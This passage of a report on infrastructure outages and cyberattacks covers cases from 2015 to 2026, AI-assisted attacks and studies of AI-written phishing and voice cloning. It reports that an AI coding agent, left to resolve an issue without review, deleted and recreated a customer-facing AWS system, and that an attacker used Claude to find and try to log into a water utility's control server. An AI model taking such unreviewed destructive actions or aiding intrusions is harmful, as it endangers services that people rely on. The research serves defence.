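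Microsoft mostly attributed the length of the outage to problems with repair, though it is unclear how long the company took to find the defect. Engineers usually undo a bad update by restoring the previous version, but Microsoft's tools could not quickly reverse a change made several months earlier. Its engineers had to write a new update that restored the old behaviour. Waiting traffic also overwhelmed servers as soon as they came back. The engineers would have faced both problems even if they had found the defect immediately.

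The outage also weakened defences against phishing. Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026), quoting the technology site Neowin, reports that Microsoft was slower to remove malicious emails after delivery, and that some users may have been offered a way to skip the safety check on a link. An accidental outage can therefore make phishing temporarily easier. Microsoft first notified customers about 20 minutes after the widespread disruption began.

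### Who or what stopped the planes?

The day after the Microsoft outage began, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered aircraft nationwide to stay on the ground. The order lasted more than four hours according to ABC News' *FAA ground stop live updates* (2026), and about five according to CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (2026). It delayed more than 10,000 flights, according to Konkel's *Legacy tech issue led to FAA's nationwide ground stop* (2026).

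Officials gave several explanations. That evening, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy blamed old, overloaded technology. The next day, the FAA blamed an equipment issue during an upgrade of its telecoms network, and Duffy said early findings pointed to work by the contractor L3Harris at a remote site (Berger and Rose, 2026, *FAA blames Friday's ground stop on 'equipment issue' during telecoms network upgrade*). Sources told CBS News that a network update had caused a reboot and then a crash.

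These explanations could all be true. If the main problem was old equipment, the FAA needs money to replace it, but if it was the upgrade, the FAA needs to replace equipment more carefully. Duffy was asking Congress for billions of dollars for modernisation at the time, so blaming old equipment suited him, though he could still be right.

Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said on television that AI might instead have been responsible for the ground stop, citing conversations with technology executives whom he did not name. *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech* (Matishak, 2026) recounts how this and other shifting explanations undercut the government's efforts to reassure the public. A failed upgrade is enough to explain the ground stop without AI. Five days after the ground stop, Mullin told Congress that he was 98 per cent confident that foreign adversaries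 had not hacked the system. The FBI had found no sign of malicious activity there, in the Microsoft outage, or in the failures at banks and the National Security Agency around the same time.

Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, suggested a more indirect role for technology at the same hearing. He said that advances in computing were leading organisations to patch and upgrade their systems more often, and that people should expect some disruption as a result. This is plausible, because if one update in 10,000 causes an outage, companies that install twice as many updates will have twice as many of these outages, even though each update is as safe as before. AI that finds software flaws could therefore cause outages by prompting more updates, without acting directly on a power station or an airport. However, nobody has shown that AI caused these particular outages, and installing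 fewer patches would leave more known flaws open to attackers.

Whether a cyberattack caused an outage makes little difference to a stranded passenger. Nick Andersen, the acting director of the US cyber agency CISA, responded to the outages by urging organisations to build systems that can withstand any kind of failure (Starks, 2026, *Cyberattack or no, parade of tech outages highlight need for resilient systems*). Leiserson's testimony to Congress the following month, *Upheaval, Action, Leadership* (2026), likewise used a technology outage alongside three cyber incidents to illustrate the challenges facing cybersecurity.

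### An AI tool and a 13-hour interruption

In one reported outage, an AI tool made the faulty change itself. The Financial Times reported that Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), had a 13-hour interruption in mid-December 2025 after engineers let Kiro, an AI coding agent, resolve an issue without intervention. According to The Decoder's summary, the tool chose to delete and recreate a system that customers used. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* explains that the newspaper relied on four unnamed people because AWS kept its internal report private. One of the four called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

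Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted the company about it. It also called the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Amazon had separately said that the second incident did not involve a customer-facing AWS service, so Amazon and the newspaper may partly disagree about what counts as AWS.

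Both accounts of the December event can be right, because an incident can have several root causes. The interruption would not have happened if the tool had not tried to delete the system, or if the access controls had blocked the deletion. Woods and Dekker distrust labels like "user error", and Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems rather than relying on telling the user to be more careful. Peer review would help whether a person or an AI agent proposed the next bad change.

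But Amazon went further and called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence, because any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. A person could have deleted the system, but that does not show how likely a person would have been to do it. Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. One outage cannot show whether they are, so Amazon would have to compare the rate of harmful changes made with and without AI, on similar tasks and with similar permissions.

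A spending dashboard is far less critical than a water supply, and the harm seems to have been small. But a utility could make the same two mistakes by giving an AI agent an engineer's full access and letting it act without review. Access controls would protect the utility even if nobody could explain the agent's choice afterwards.

### Slow to diagnose or slow to repair

The table measures both times from the start of each outage, so they overlap and should not be added together.

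| Outage | Early explanation | Time until the cause was known | Time until service returned | Evidence for the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, 2025 | An attack, or a faulty storage service | About 2 hours | 3 hours for most traffic, over 5½ for everything | Service recovered with an older file |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | Renewables, in public debate | 5 months for the sequence, 11 for root causes | 12 hours in Portugal, 16 in Spain | Data from generators, large users and grid operators |
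| Microsoft 365, 2026 | Unclear | Unclear, with a preliminary report after 3 days | Almost 24 hours | Microsoft's own investigation |
| US flights, 2026 | Overloaded old equipment | Preliminary account the next day | 4 to 5 hours | Early findings about a contractor's upgrade |
| AWS, 2025 | Disputed | Unclear | 13 hours, according to the press | An internal report that AWS did not publish |

Slow diagnosis clearly prolonged only the Cloudflare outage. Better diagnostic tools, including AI, could have shortened it for customers by up to two hours. In Spain and Portugal, a quicker explanation would have shortened the period in which the grid might fail again in the same way, but probably not the blackout itself. Microsoft mainly needed a faster way to undo an old change and to bring servers back without overloading them. An organisation that measures only the length of its outages could easily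 choose the wrong remedy.

The 2003 blackout would fit badly in this table because its most important diagnosis was needed before the power went out. The operators didn't realize that their alarms were silent because the software had failed. Engineers later spent weeks finding the fault in the code, but a simple warning that the alarms had stopped working would have been enough for the operators that afternoon. Bainbridge's advice that automatic systems should fail in obvious ways fits this case almost exactly.

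### Which failures get a report

Famous outages are poor guides to ordinary ones. The Iberian blackout was the worst in Europe for two decades, Cloudflare's outage was its worst in six years, and ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators, says large blackouts in Europe are rare. Companies also seldom publish detailed accounts of failures they fixed in minutes.

Published reports can greatly exaggerate how long diagnosis takes if they cover only the hardest outages. Suppose a company has 100 outages and diagnoses 95 of them in ten minutes each and the other five in three hours each. The average is under 19 minutes. If the company publishes reports only on the five hard cases, a reader will conclude that diagnosis takes three hours, about ten times the actual average.

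A second bias is against failures whose causes were never found, which matter most to the worry about untraceable causes. Investigators of these failures have no satisfying final report to publish. Published cases therefore leave out many of the failures that are easiest to explain and probably many of the hardest. They show that people can sometimes explain very complicated failures, but not how often people fail to.

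It also matters who writes a report. Cloudflare was frank about its wrong guesses, but it chose which clues and internal messages to publish. ENTSO-E chose panel leaders from countries where the power had stayed on, although experts from the Spanish and Portuguese grid operators also sat on the panel. It left legal responsibility to national authorities, which may have made it easier for companies to hand over their data. For the AWS outage, outsiders have only the accounts of the company and four anonymous people, even though a written report exists.

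## Attacks on infrastructure before and after attackers used AI

Unlike a faulty update, an attacker can erase the traces of a failure and interfere with repairs, as attackers did at power companies in Ukraine in 2015 and in Poland in 2025. In 2021 the owner of a US fuel pipeline shut it down because nobody could tell how far an intruder had got. None of these attacks depended on AI, so they are a baseline for judging what AI has changed.

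### Ukraine's grid, 2015

On 23 December 2015, attackers cut the power at three regional electricity companies in Ukraine within about half an hour of each other. They operated the controls remotely through real accounts. All three companies had found the same malware on their computers, and it had reportedly arrived in phishing emails. ICS-CERT, the US team that had examined the Illinois water pump, suspected that the attackers had used the malware to collect passwords, but was still checking this when it published its findings.

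Operators had little trouble diagnosing the attack, because some watched their own cursors move across the screen and open circuit breakers, but they could not take back control. The attackers had also damaged devices that pass commands to substations and flooded a call centre with phone calls so that customers could not get through. About 225,000 customers lost power.

Service returned within about six hours because crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. The companies kept running their networks in a limited way long after power was restored. A grid with fewer manual switches, or fewer people who knew how to use them, would probably have taken longer to recover.

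### Colonial Pipeline, 2021

Colonial's pipeline carries almost half the fuel used on the US East Coast. Shortly before 5 a.m. on 7 May 2021, an employee found a ransom note on a computer. The attackers had entered the company's network about a week earlier, using the password to an old remote-access account that required no second proof of identity. The password was later found in a batch of leaked passwords, so an employee may have reused it elsewhere, but Mandiant's investigators could not determine how the attackers had obtained it. Verizon would count this as a breach with a human element, though there is no sign that the attackers deceived anyone at Colonial.

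Colonial's staff had shut down the whole pipeline by about ten past six because the company did not know how far the intrusion had spread. The attackers had locked business computers, but Mandiant found no sign that they had reached the pipeline's controls. Colonial paid a ransom of about $4.4 million and restarted the pipeline on 12 May. By then many filling stations in the south-east had run dry, partly because drivers were hoarding petrol.

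Colonial's shutdown may well have been the right decision given what staff knew at six in the morning, but it shows that uncertainty can stop a service that an attacker never reached. If the company had been able to check its control network within hours, it might have restarted sooner, although it also had to restore some business systems.

### Poland's energy sites, 2025

The Polish attacks took place on 29 December 2025, during freezing weather and snowstorms. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the country's national computer emergency response team, describes sabotage at 30 or more wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a combined heat and power plant that supplies almost half a million customers. The attackers entered the farms' networks through firewalls that were open to the internet and required only a password. Much of the control equipment behind the firewalls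 still had its default password.

Grid operators lost contact with the farms, but the farms kept generating. CERT Polska adds that losing all 30 would not have destabilised the Polish grid that day. The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* reports that a senior minister had said the attacks came "very close" to causing a blackout for almost 500,000 people. That seems inconsistent with the technical findings on the farms. Losing the large heating plant in midwinter would have been more dangerous.

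Intruders had been exploring that plant's network since the spring, and security software had flagged a probable attempt to steal passwords months before the sabotage. On the day of the sabotage, antivirus software failed to recognise the attackers' data-wiping program. Another security tool stopped the program on more than 100 machines when it began altering decoy files, and stopped a second version later that day.

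At about seven in the morning, the steam turbine and water treatment system stopped at a smaller plant that heats the homes of about 50,000 people. Contractors were doing maintenance there, so the company assumed they had made a mistake and reported the event only for information. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* explains that the team investigated anyway because it knew about the other attacks. Without those attacks, the stoppage might still be recorded as a contractor's error, and nobody knows how many other failures recorded that way were attacks.

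Operators recovered quickly despite the wrong diagnosis. They reset the controllers to their factory settings and reloaded stored copies of their programs, and no customer lost heat or power. But they began the recovery at about 7:30, and the attacker stayed active in the network until 10:10 and could have stopped the turbine again. The resets also deleted the controllers' logs, and the manufacturer confirmed that nobody could recover them. The investigators in the hypothetical pump failure faced the same choice between restarting quickly and explaining the failure.

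CERT Polska needed more than three months to trace the attack. The attacker had wrecked the device used to enter the plant, and laboratory work recovered nothing from it. The analysts first suspected that someone had accidentally exposed the device to the internet, but ruled that out. They then learned that the device belonged to a grid operator's private mobile network, and traced the attack back through that network to a wind farm. The plant and the wind farm had no other connection. The network's settings let any device on it contact any other, a common setup in Poland.

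The Record emphasises that the investigators benefited from one router's older software, which happened to keep its event log through a factory reset, much as a forgotten data recorder helped to explain the Three Mile Island accident. Logs from the mobile operator and the attacked plant's network also helped. Even so, the analysts never learned how the attacker got the router's password.

Experts also disagreed about who was responsible. CERT Polska linked the main attacks to a group associated with Russia's Federal Security Service, while the security companies ESET and Dragos had attributed them with moderate confidence to a different group, according to The Hacker News (2026). A formal attribution to the Security Service followed in July. In September, Dragos' chief executive still blamed the group he holds responsible for the Ukrainian blackout (Lee, 2026, *Critical infrastructure is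 racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*). Attribution matters for sanctions and diplomacy but doesn't change which repairs the plants need.

AI played only a minor role. CERT Polska concluded that a language model had probably written one function in the program that wiped the manufacturer's files, because the function contained nonsensical comments that a human programmer would be unlikely to write. The function was apparently meant to save time but made the program slower.

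### The alert of November 2026

Less than a year later, attackers were using AI for much more of their work. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert dated 30 November, warns about software that uses AI agents to automate stages of a cyberattack. CISA had responded to "numerous incidents" involving these frameworks at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations.

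According to CISA, the frameworks let attackers work faster, reach more organisations and try more routes into each, but do not change the techniques attackers use or the weaknesses they target. In its alert, CISA does not say how many incidents there were, how many involved infrastructure or whether any interrupted a service.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave a very similar account a week earlier. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the centre had seen AI-assisted attacks increase since September, and that they all used known weaknesses. Many of the tools began as software for authorised security testing, and cheap AI models have made them affordable to run.

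The same agency had sounded calmer shortly before. Martin (2026) recounts in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that in late September, officials had not seen attacks rise in step with the record number of software fixes. In early November, they had still not seen a matching rise in the exploitation of software flaws. Both statements can be consistent with the agency's later one. Attackers may have switched to AI tools without attacking much more often, or the increase may have become clear only in November. An agency can also count an attack as AI-assisted only if investigators recognise the tool, and they get better at that once they know what to look for.

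### Why speed makes response more important

An intruder usually needs time between getting in and doing damage. At the smaller Polish plant, the intruder took eleven days. Defenders can prevent the damage if they detect and remove the intruder within that time. Otherwise, they have to recover from it.

Suppose that ten utilities would need 12 hours, then 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 8, 10, 20 and 60 days to find and remove an intruder. If an attacker needs eleven days to cause damage, eight of them would remove the intruder in time. If AI cuts the attacker's time to 18 hours, only one would. The other seven would respond as fast as before, but they would have to restore a damaged system instead of removing an intruder from a working one. The industrial organisations in Christopher's survey detected only about half of incidents within 24 hours.

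If attackers target ten times as many organisations and succeed equally often, they will cause ten times as many intrusions, and defenders would have to stop 90 per cent of these to get back to the old number. Utilities that share one team of outside investigators may also need it at the same time.

CISA recommends several basic protections, such as prompt patching and login methods that phishing cannot defeat. Much of its other advice concerns preparing a response:

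- **Rehearsal.** Organisations should write response plans for incidents involving these frameworks and practise them regularly.
- **Preapproved containment.** They should name the people who may act during an incident, and approve and test the containment steps beforehand.
- **Evidence.** Teams should practise preserving evidence quickly, including copies of disks and of computers' memory, and should keep logs on a separate system that intruders cannot alter.

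Testing the containment steps matters as much as approving them. An office can disconnect a suspicious computer with little disruption, but a utility that disconnects the wrong machine causes its own outage. In Zurier's *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (2026), Harry Thomas, co-founder of the security company Frenos, describes someone at a small water utility who gets an alert at two in the morning and must work out what can be unplugged without interrupting the water supply. Other practitioners told Zurier that a rural hospital or water utility may have nobody watching alerts overnight. They want the government to help pay for shared monitoring and regional response teams, which seems more useful to such a utility than another plan it doesn't have the staff to carry out.

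Preserving evidence is also harder when time is short, because few people will stop to work out a procedure during an emergency. The Polish operators might have kept their logs if copying a controller's memory before resetting it had been a practised, five-minute step.

The NCSC official Dave Chismon has argued that defenders can use AI to speed up their work, but less freely than attackers can. A utility whose own AI agent crashes a server may cut off its customers' water, while an attacker whose agent does the same loses only one of many targets.

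### An AI-assisted attempt on a water utility

The best-documented attempt to reach industrial equipment with AI took place in January 2026 at a water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area of Mexico. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* bases its account on more than 350 files, mostly programs written by AI, that the security company Gambit recovered while investigating break-ins at Mexican government bodies. The unknown attacker used two commercial products, Anthropic's Claude for planning and technical work and OpenAI's GPT models for analysing the information gathered.

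The attacker had already broken into the utility's office network and seems to have had no particular interest in or knowledge of industrial systems. Claude found a server linking the office network to the plant's systems, identified it as important and suggested it as a target. The attacker then used Claude to try to log in, but failed. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker got into the control systems.

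According to Dragos, AI cut the time needed to build tools from days or weeks to hours and supplied knowledge of industrial systems that the attacker lacked. It contributed no new techniques or ways to manipulate a plant. The company concludes that relying on prevention alone is becoming less effective and that utilities also need monitoring. That may be true, but in this case the login, a preventive measure, blocked the attacker.

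To disrupt a service, an attacker who has reached the office network must still get to the control equipment, learn enough about the process to affect it, and cause more disruption than operators can quickly reverse.

| Attack | Way in | Control equipment | Effect on service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | Phishing, probably | Attackers operated it | Power cuts of up to about six hours |
| Colonial, 2021 | Stolen password | No sign that attackers reached it | Owner stopped the pipeline for five days |
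| Polish wind and solar farms, 2025 | Firewalls that required only a password | Attackers damaged it | Generation continued |
| Smaller Polish heating plant, 2025 | Mobile network shared with a wind farm, and a default password | Attackers stopped it | Brief stoppage, no loss of heat |
| Mexican water utility, 2026, with AI | Unclear | Login attempts failed | None reported |

The attack in the table with the largest effect on customers apparently never reached the control equipment, while sabotage at about 30 Polish farms affected no customers. The number of networks that attackers enter with AI is therefore a poor measure of physical danger. But the Mexican case offers little reassurance, because AI models have become far more capable since January 2026.

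### What AI models can do in tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks by having them attack simulated networks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a corporate network, which it managed in three runs out of ten. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts in May. It also became the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

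Both simulations contained deliberately placed weaknesses. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) used a harder corporate network that had passed a security design review and had no intentional way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished (an unrelated technical problem stopped the twelfth), and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time (EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests*, 2026). The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

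Thesis9 also lists conditions that made the task easier. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against cyberattacks, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. Twelve successes in twelve attempts is strong evidence of a high success rate under these conditions, because a run of twelve would happen less than 5 per cent of the time if the true rate were below about 78 per cent. The result is much weaker evidence about a network with an alert security team, because nobody measured how often such a team would have noticed the model and cut it off.

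The earlier industrial simulation is more relevant to infrastructure, but it too lacked active defenders, and three successes in ten attempts leave a lot of uncertainty. A simulated plant also has no crew that can drive out and operate the switches by hand. These tests mainly show that attackers could soon have both the skill and the money to break into a well-designed corporate network. The NCSC responded to the December result by telling organisations to reassess their resilience immediately (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

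### If software becomes the cheaper way in

These results challenge the claim that the main danger comes from people. Attackers deceive staff partly because finding and exploiting a software flaw takes rare skill. If AI supplies that skill, they may not need to deceive anyone. Exploited flaws are already the most common entry point in Verizon's and Mandiant's counts. The infrastructure experts left AI vulnerability discovery off their final list of risks in 2024.

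There is good evidence that the skill of finding unknown flaws is becoming easier to obtain. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests in which models looked for such flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63 per cent of the easy challenges and 39 per cent of the hard ones, compared with 14 and 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the most difficult category. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, also warned that attackers can now find and exploit long-tolerated flaws at enormous scale (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

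Deception may remain important even if AI makes exploits cheaper, because AI can make deception cheaper too. Suppose that a successful deception costs a criminal $2,000 and a working exploit costs $20,000. If AI cuts both costs by 90 per cent, deception is still cheaper, at $200 against $2,000. If it cuts the cost of deception by half and the cost of an exploit by 99 per cent, the exploit becomes cheaper, at $200 against $1,000. The effect therefore depends on how far each cost falls, and estimating it requires evidence about AI-written phishing as well as software exploits.

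AI also helps software makers find and fix flaws. Horne says the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand in one month. An up-to-date office network may therefore become safer. But owners replace and patch operational technology (OT) much more slowly, so plants could stay exposed to flaws long after others have fixed them. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports an NCSC forecast that by 2028 attackers will probably use AI to exploit known flaws in old infrastructure technology at scale.

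The recent cases don't clearly support either side of this argument. In Poland, the attackers relied heavily on default passwords and on logins that required no second proof of identity. Martin reports that AI models from several developers reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. These methods don't require deceiving an employee or discovering a new flaw. The remedy for a default password is to change it rather than to train staff to spot suspicious emails, even if leaving it in place could be called a human failure.

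Attacks via humans, which the infrastructure panel ranked second, may therefore become a smaller share of the total, which would weaken that part of the human-factors claim. But poor response, which the panel ranked first, should matter more if intrusions become faster and more frequent, however they begin.

The benefit of a better response is harder to estimate. Lee writes that industrial organisations with comprehensive monitoring detected and contained ransomware in 5 days on average, compared with 42 days across the industry. The figures are Dragos' own, and organisations that can afford such monitoring probably also have more staff and better backups. Even a fast response may come too late if an attack takes only hours. The operator then depends on preparations such as stored copies of controller programs and crews who can work the equipment by hand.

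## Experiments on phishing written by AI and on defences against it

How well AI can write phishing messages, and what each message costs, partly determine whether deceiving staff stays cheaper than exploiting software. Researchers measure both by sending people harmless phishing emails and recording who clicks the link. Most recent experiments concern spear phishing, in which the attacker tailors each message to its recipient, a task that used to take a person's time.

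### Four cents instead of half an hour

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, built a tool that looks someone up on the web, profiles them, and writes and sends them an email. They recruited 101 people around universities, told them to expect targeted marketing emails, and randomly sent each person one of four kinds of phishing email. Ordinary spam, edited until it passed email filters, drew clicks from 12 per cent of recipients. An email written by human experts and the fully automated emails each drew clicks from 54 per cent, and AI emails that a person could correct before sending drew clicks from 56 per cent.

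Each group had only about 25 people, so the 12 per cent is three clicks, and the true rate for the automated emails could plausibly be anywhere from 35 to 70 per cent. The gap between the spam and the automated emails is still too large to be luck. AI tied with the experts, but they wrote a single email about research jobs for their whole group, while the tool wrote a separate one for each person. AI therefore matched a good mass mailing, which is easier than matching an expert who has studied each target.

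The evidence for savings is clearer than the evidence on click rates. The team took about 34 minutes to research and write one email by hand, while the tool did it for roughly four cents. Its profiles were accurate and useful in 88 per cent of cases. Language models also write fluently in many languages, so a gang no longer needs a member who speaks the victim's language.

AI helps an attacker more when there are more targets. A spy agency targeting five engineers at a power company can write all five emails by hand in under three hours, so AI saves it very little. A criminal targeting 5,000 people would need more than 2,800 hours to write the emails by hand, but could produce them with the tool for about $200.

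### A larger trial with lower click rates

In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) ran a much bigger test on the 7,741 staff of a German university, as part of its regular phishing training. Their software searched for each person's email address, summarised the results and wrote an email based on them, for about three cents each. Of the 3,310 people sent one of these emails, 10.0 per cent clicked. Generic emails drew clicks from about 4 per cent, whether a person or an AI model had written them. A senior researcher who spent seven minutes on each email did best, with 24 clicks from 99 delivered.

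Czybik and colleagues probably overstate the effect of personalisation when they conclude that it almost triples the click rate. Only people with some public information online could receive a personalised email, while most of the generic emails went to people with none, and the two groups may differ. The researchers also sent generic emails to about 600 people who did have public information. Click rates in this group averaged roughly 7 per cent for the AI-written email and 5 per cent for the human-written one. Compared with this group, which is a fairer baseline, personalisation raised the click rate by a factor of one and a half to two.

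The 10 per cent is also hard to compare with the 54 per cent in the earlier study. The German staff knew that a phishing exercise was coming, which should have made them careful, while Heiding and colleagues' volunteers were expecting emails. The German team used small models that run on a single graphics card, to imitate an attacker who avoids commercial services. An attacker with one of today's best models would probably exceed 10 per cent, as the hand-written emails did.

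More personal information did not always help the attacker. People with the longest profiles clicked on 6.3 per cent of the personalised emails, about half the rate of everyone else. Czybik and colleagues found that when the model had a lot of material, it paraphrased more and strayed from the facts that would have made the email convincing.

Francia, Hansen and colleagues (*Engineered Persuasion*, 2026) examined why personal details help or hurt a phishing email. They asked 180 working Americans about their jobs, had a model write eight phishing emails for each person, and asked participants what they would do with each email. When the model knew only the person's workplace, participants said they would open the link 31.9 per cent of the time. When it also knew their name, duties, a colleague and a shared project, the figure rose to 43.0 per cent. Wrong details showed participants that an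 email was phishing. One participant who was told to bring lesson plans said, "I don't do lesson plans".

Everyone in that survey knew the emails were simulated phishing and had no real inbox to protect, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often people would click in practice. The rise from one level of detail to the next is more informative, since the same people judged all the levels.

### When a better message matters

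An attacker often needs only one person to click. If each of *n* people clicks with probability *p*, and nobody's choice depends on anyone else's, the chance of at least one click is

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Email | Click rate | At least one of 5 engineers | At least one of 200 staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, Czybik and colleagues | 4% | 18% | Over 99.9% |
| AI-personalised, Czybik and colleagues | 10% | 41% | Over 99.9% |
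| Spam, Heiding and colleagues | 12% | 47% | Over 99.9% |
| Personalised by hand, Czybik and colleagues | 24% | 75% | Over 99.9% |
| Fully automated, Heiding and colleagues | 54% | 98% | Over 99.9% |

The quality of a phishing message matters a great deal if only five people have access to the control system. An attacker who can write to 200 people and needs a click from only one of them can succeed with crude spam.

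The wording of the email also matters in a large organisation if most clicks don't give the attacker usable access. If only one click in fifty does, emailing 200 recipients succeeds 15 per cent of the time with the generic email and 33 per cent of the time with the AI-personalised one. Defences that stop most clicks from giving access therefore make the wording important again, although they reduce the total risk.

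The engineers' responses would not really be independent, which mostly favours the defender. Colleagues share habits and training, and if all five engineers would react identically, the chance of at least one click is the same as for one person, 12 or 54 per cent. One engineer may also warn the other four. But Francia and colleagues found that personal detail made people less likely to choose to report the email. That option fell from about 25 per cent of all responses at the lowest level of detail to 16 per cent at the highest. Among five people acting independently, the chance that at least one reports the email would drop from 77 to 58 per cent.

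### Cloned voices and live calls

A phone call lets an attacker answer objections and bypass email filters. The North Carolina Department of Information Technology (2026) quotes Mandiant's warning that such interactive attacks are much more resistant to automated controls. Calls used to be expensive because a person had to make each one.

In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) tested voice phishing, or "vishing", without a human caller. Their bot telephoned 240 people who were playing a secretary at an invented company. Each took three calls, one of which tried to extract a password, a social security number or the chief executive's direct line. The bot succeeded with 124 of them, or 52 per cent, and each success cost about a dollar or less.

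Warnings made participants much less likely to give the secret away. Of the 60 told only to be professional, 77 per cent disclosed it, compared with 33 per cent of the 60 told that the company had already been targeted by such calls and that they were responsible for protecting its information. The secrets were fictional, so participants had less reason to guard them than a real secretary would, and the strongly warned group could probably guess what the study was about. The bot ran on a model from 2023, so a current one should hold a more natural conversation.

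In *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, Heiding, Verdun and colleagues (2026) tested newer AI voices on 4,100 American adults, who heard a recording or read a transcript of a scam call rather than taking one. Of these, 16.5 per cent said they would or might comply, and up to 36 per cent did when the caller pretended to be a relative in distress. Some AI voices persuaded people about as well as human ones. The researchers estimate that scam calls lose money with a human caller paid US wages but would be profitable with several of the AI models. They see this as the main danger, more than any superhuman skill at persuasion.

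A caller can use a cloned voice to impersonate a specific person. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, listeners heard a real recording followed by a clone of the same speaker, and the typical listener judged the two voices to be the same person 83 per cent of the time. When the recordings came from two different people with similar voices, this fell to 11 per cent. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), 22 listeners did worse than chance at telling AI callers from human ones, though the clips lasted only 10 to 15 seconds.

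These listeners did not know the speakers, and *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* suggests that a clone may be less convincing to someone who knows the real voice well. A control-room operator might notice something odd about a clone of a shift partner of ten years, but probably not about a clone of an executive heard twice a year or a supplier's engineer. Fraudsters exploited such unfamiliarity long before the current models. In 2019, according to *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Threats* (2026), they used a cloned voice of a German chief executive to take $243,000 from a UK energy subsidiary.

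### Does training help?

Most large employers train staff to recognise phishing, and many also send simulated attacks that show a lesson to anyone who clicks. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) tested such training at UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system. Over eight months, more than 19,500 employees received simulated phishing emails. Employees who clicked saw different kinds of lesson in four randomly assigned groups, and only an error page in a fifth.

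The trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the untrained one. How recently someone had completed the compulsory annual course made no detectable difference. The subject of the fake message mattered far more than either. A message about an Outlook password fooled 1.8 per cent of recipients, while one about holiday policy fooled 30.8 per cent. By the end of the experiment, 56 per cent of employees had clicked at least once.

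That last figure also allows a rough check of the independence assumption. Each employee received about 7.5 emails, and about 12.7 per cent of emails drew a click. If clicks were independent, about 64 per cent of employees would have clicked at least once. The real figure is lower because some employees are much more likely to click than others.

Other workplace trials also found small gains at best. As Ho and colleagues recount, *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) followed 14,000 company employees for 15 months and found that those who received training clicked more often than those who did not. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a smaller study by the same team as the 2021 one, found a modest benefit. But employees who got only an email warning of consequences for future failures did just as well, so the benefit may come from being reminded of phishing rather than from the training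 content.

Defenders of training can reply that the hospital hardly delivered any. More than half of the lessons ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24 per cent of them. Those who finished an interactive lesson were 19 per cent less likely to fall for a later phishing email than those who were shown one but did not finish it. Perhaps careful people are more likely to finish. Ho and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the difference, because finishing a static page of advice brought no such benefit. Their argument is reasonable, but answering questions takes more patience than scrolling down a page, so the interactive lessons may have picked out more careful people.

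Defenders of training can also point to laboratory studies, in which volunteers take time over the material and usually improve, and to the effect of the warnings in Figueiredo and colleagues' calls. Those warnings came just before the phone rang, however, and earlier studies reviewed by Ho and colleagues found that improvements from training disappeared after one to five months. Czybik and colleagues still recommend training as one layer of defence. They report that generic emails at their university drew fewer clicks than similar ones had in 2024, though they note that holidays and unused accounts may explain part of the drop.

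An employer has to judge training by its effect on everyone assigned to it, including those who close the training page. If training cuts the click rate from 10 to 8.3 per cent, the chance that at least one of five engineers clicks falls from 41 to 35 per cent. With 200 staff, somebody will almost certainly click either way. The reduction is worth having if the training costs little, but the hospital's results give no reason to rely on it. Teaching people to report suspicious messages may be a better use of the same hour, since one report can protect everyone else. *Phishing in Organizations* treated employees as a detection system in this way, which requires only a few of them to be alert.

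### Filters that read the message

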